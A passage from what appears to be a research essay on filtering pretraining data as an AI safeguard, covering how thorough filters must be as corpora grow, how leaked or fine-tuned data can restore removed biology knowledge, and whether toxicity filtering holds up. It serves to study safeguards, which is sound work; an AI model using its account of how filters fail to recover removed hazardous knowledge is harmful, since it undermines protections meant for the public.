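The image results and those of Souly and colleagues may both be right. In every image run with contaminated data, the model saw unsafe pictures at least 150,000 times, counting repeats. If there is a threshold of a few hundred or a few thousand, all those runs were far above it, and above it the percentage of unsafe data may well determine how often the behavior appears.

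### Whether larger models need stricter filters

If a fixed number of documents is enough, the filter has to become more thorough as the corpus grows. To stay below a threshold of T harmful documents in a corpus of N documents, of which a share s is harmful, it must catch at least

1 − T / (s × N)

In the example above, this is 67% for the target corpus. For a corpus ten times larger, it is 97%.

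Larger models may also learn more from each document that gets through a filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews safeguards for models that anyone can download. It lists as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering, since they learn from fewer examples. It also notes that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again.

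Rathi and Radford similarly suggest that the effect of filtering might grow with model size at first and then shrink, once models are capable enough to learn a subject from the few passages that the filter missed. They saw no such shrinking in models of up to 1.8B parameters, although their classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens.

A rough calculation shows why it could happen later. Suppose text on a subject makes up 1% of the corpus and the filter misses 5% of that text. The 36B tokens used to train a 1.8B model would then include 18M tokens on the subject, while 15 trillion tokens would include 7.5B. Maiwald and colleagues report that fine-tuning on at most 305M tokens was enough to restore the biology knowledge filtered out of the 6.9B models in *Deep Ignorance*. The 7.5B leaked tokens would be about 25 times that amount. Each would probably teach the model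 less, because they would be scattered through unrelated material, but we could no longer assume that the filter leaves the model ignorant.

Probably none of this applies to toxicity. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that removing text on an entire field of science or engineering can build a durable safeguard into a model, but that filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, does not. They also cite knowledge filters that failed, including one applied to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Developers often don't publish how much text they removed, which makes it hard to tell why one filter worked and another failed.

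Rathi and Radford are more optimistic and expect their results to extend to filters that shape a model's character or remove stories about misaligned AI. However, they tested only the filtering of medical content. The closest evidence on toxicity suggests the opposite, because briefly fine-tuning already trained models on non-toxic web pages helped half as much at 530B parameters as at 126M. A direct test would apply the same toxicity filter to the main training corpus for models of four or five sizes, as Maiwald and colleagues did with virus data, and measure toxic output before and after post-training.
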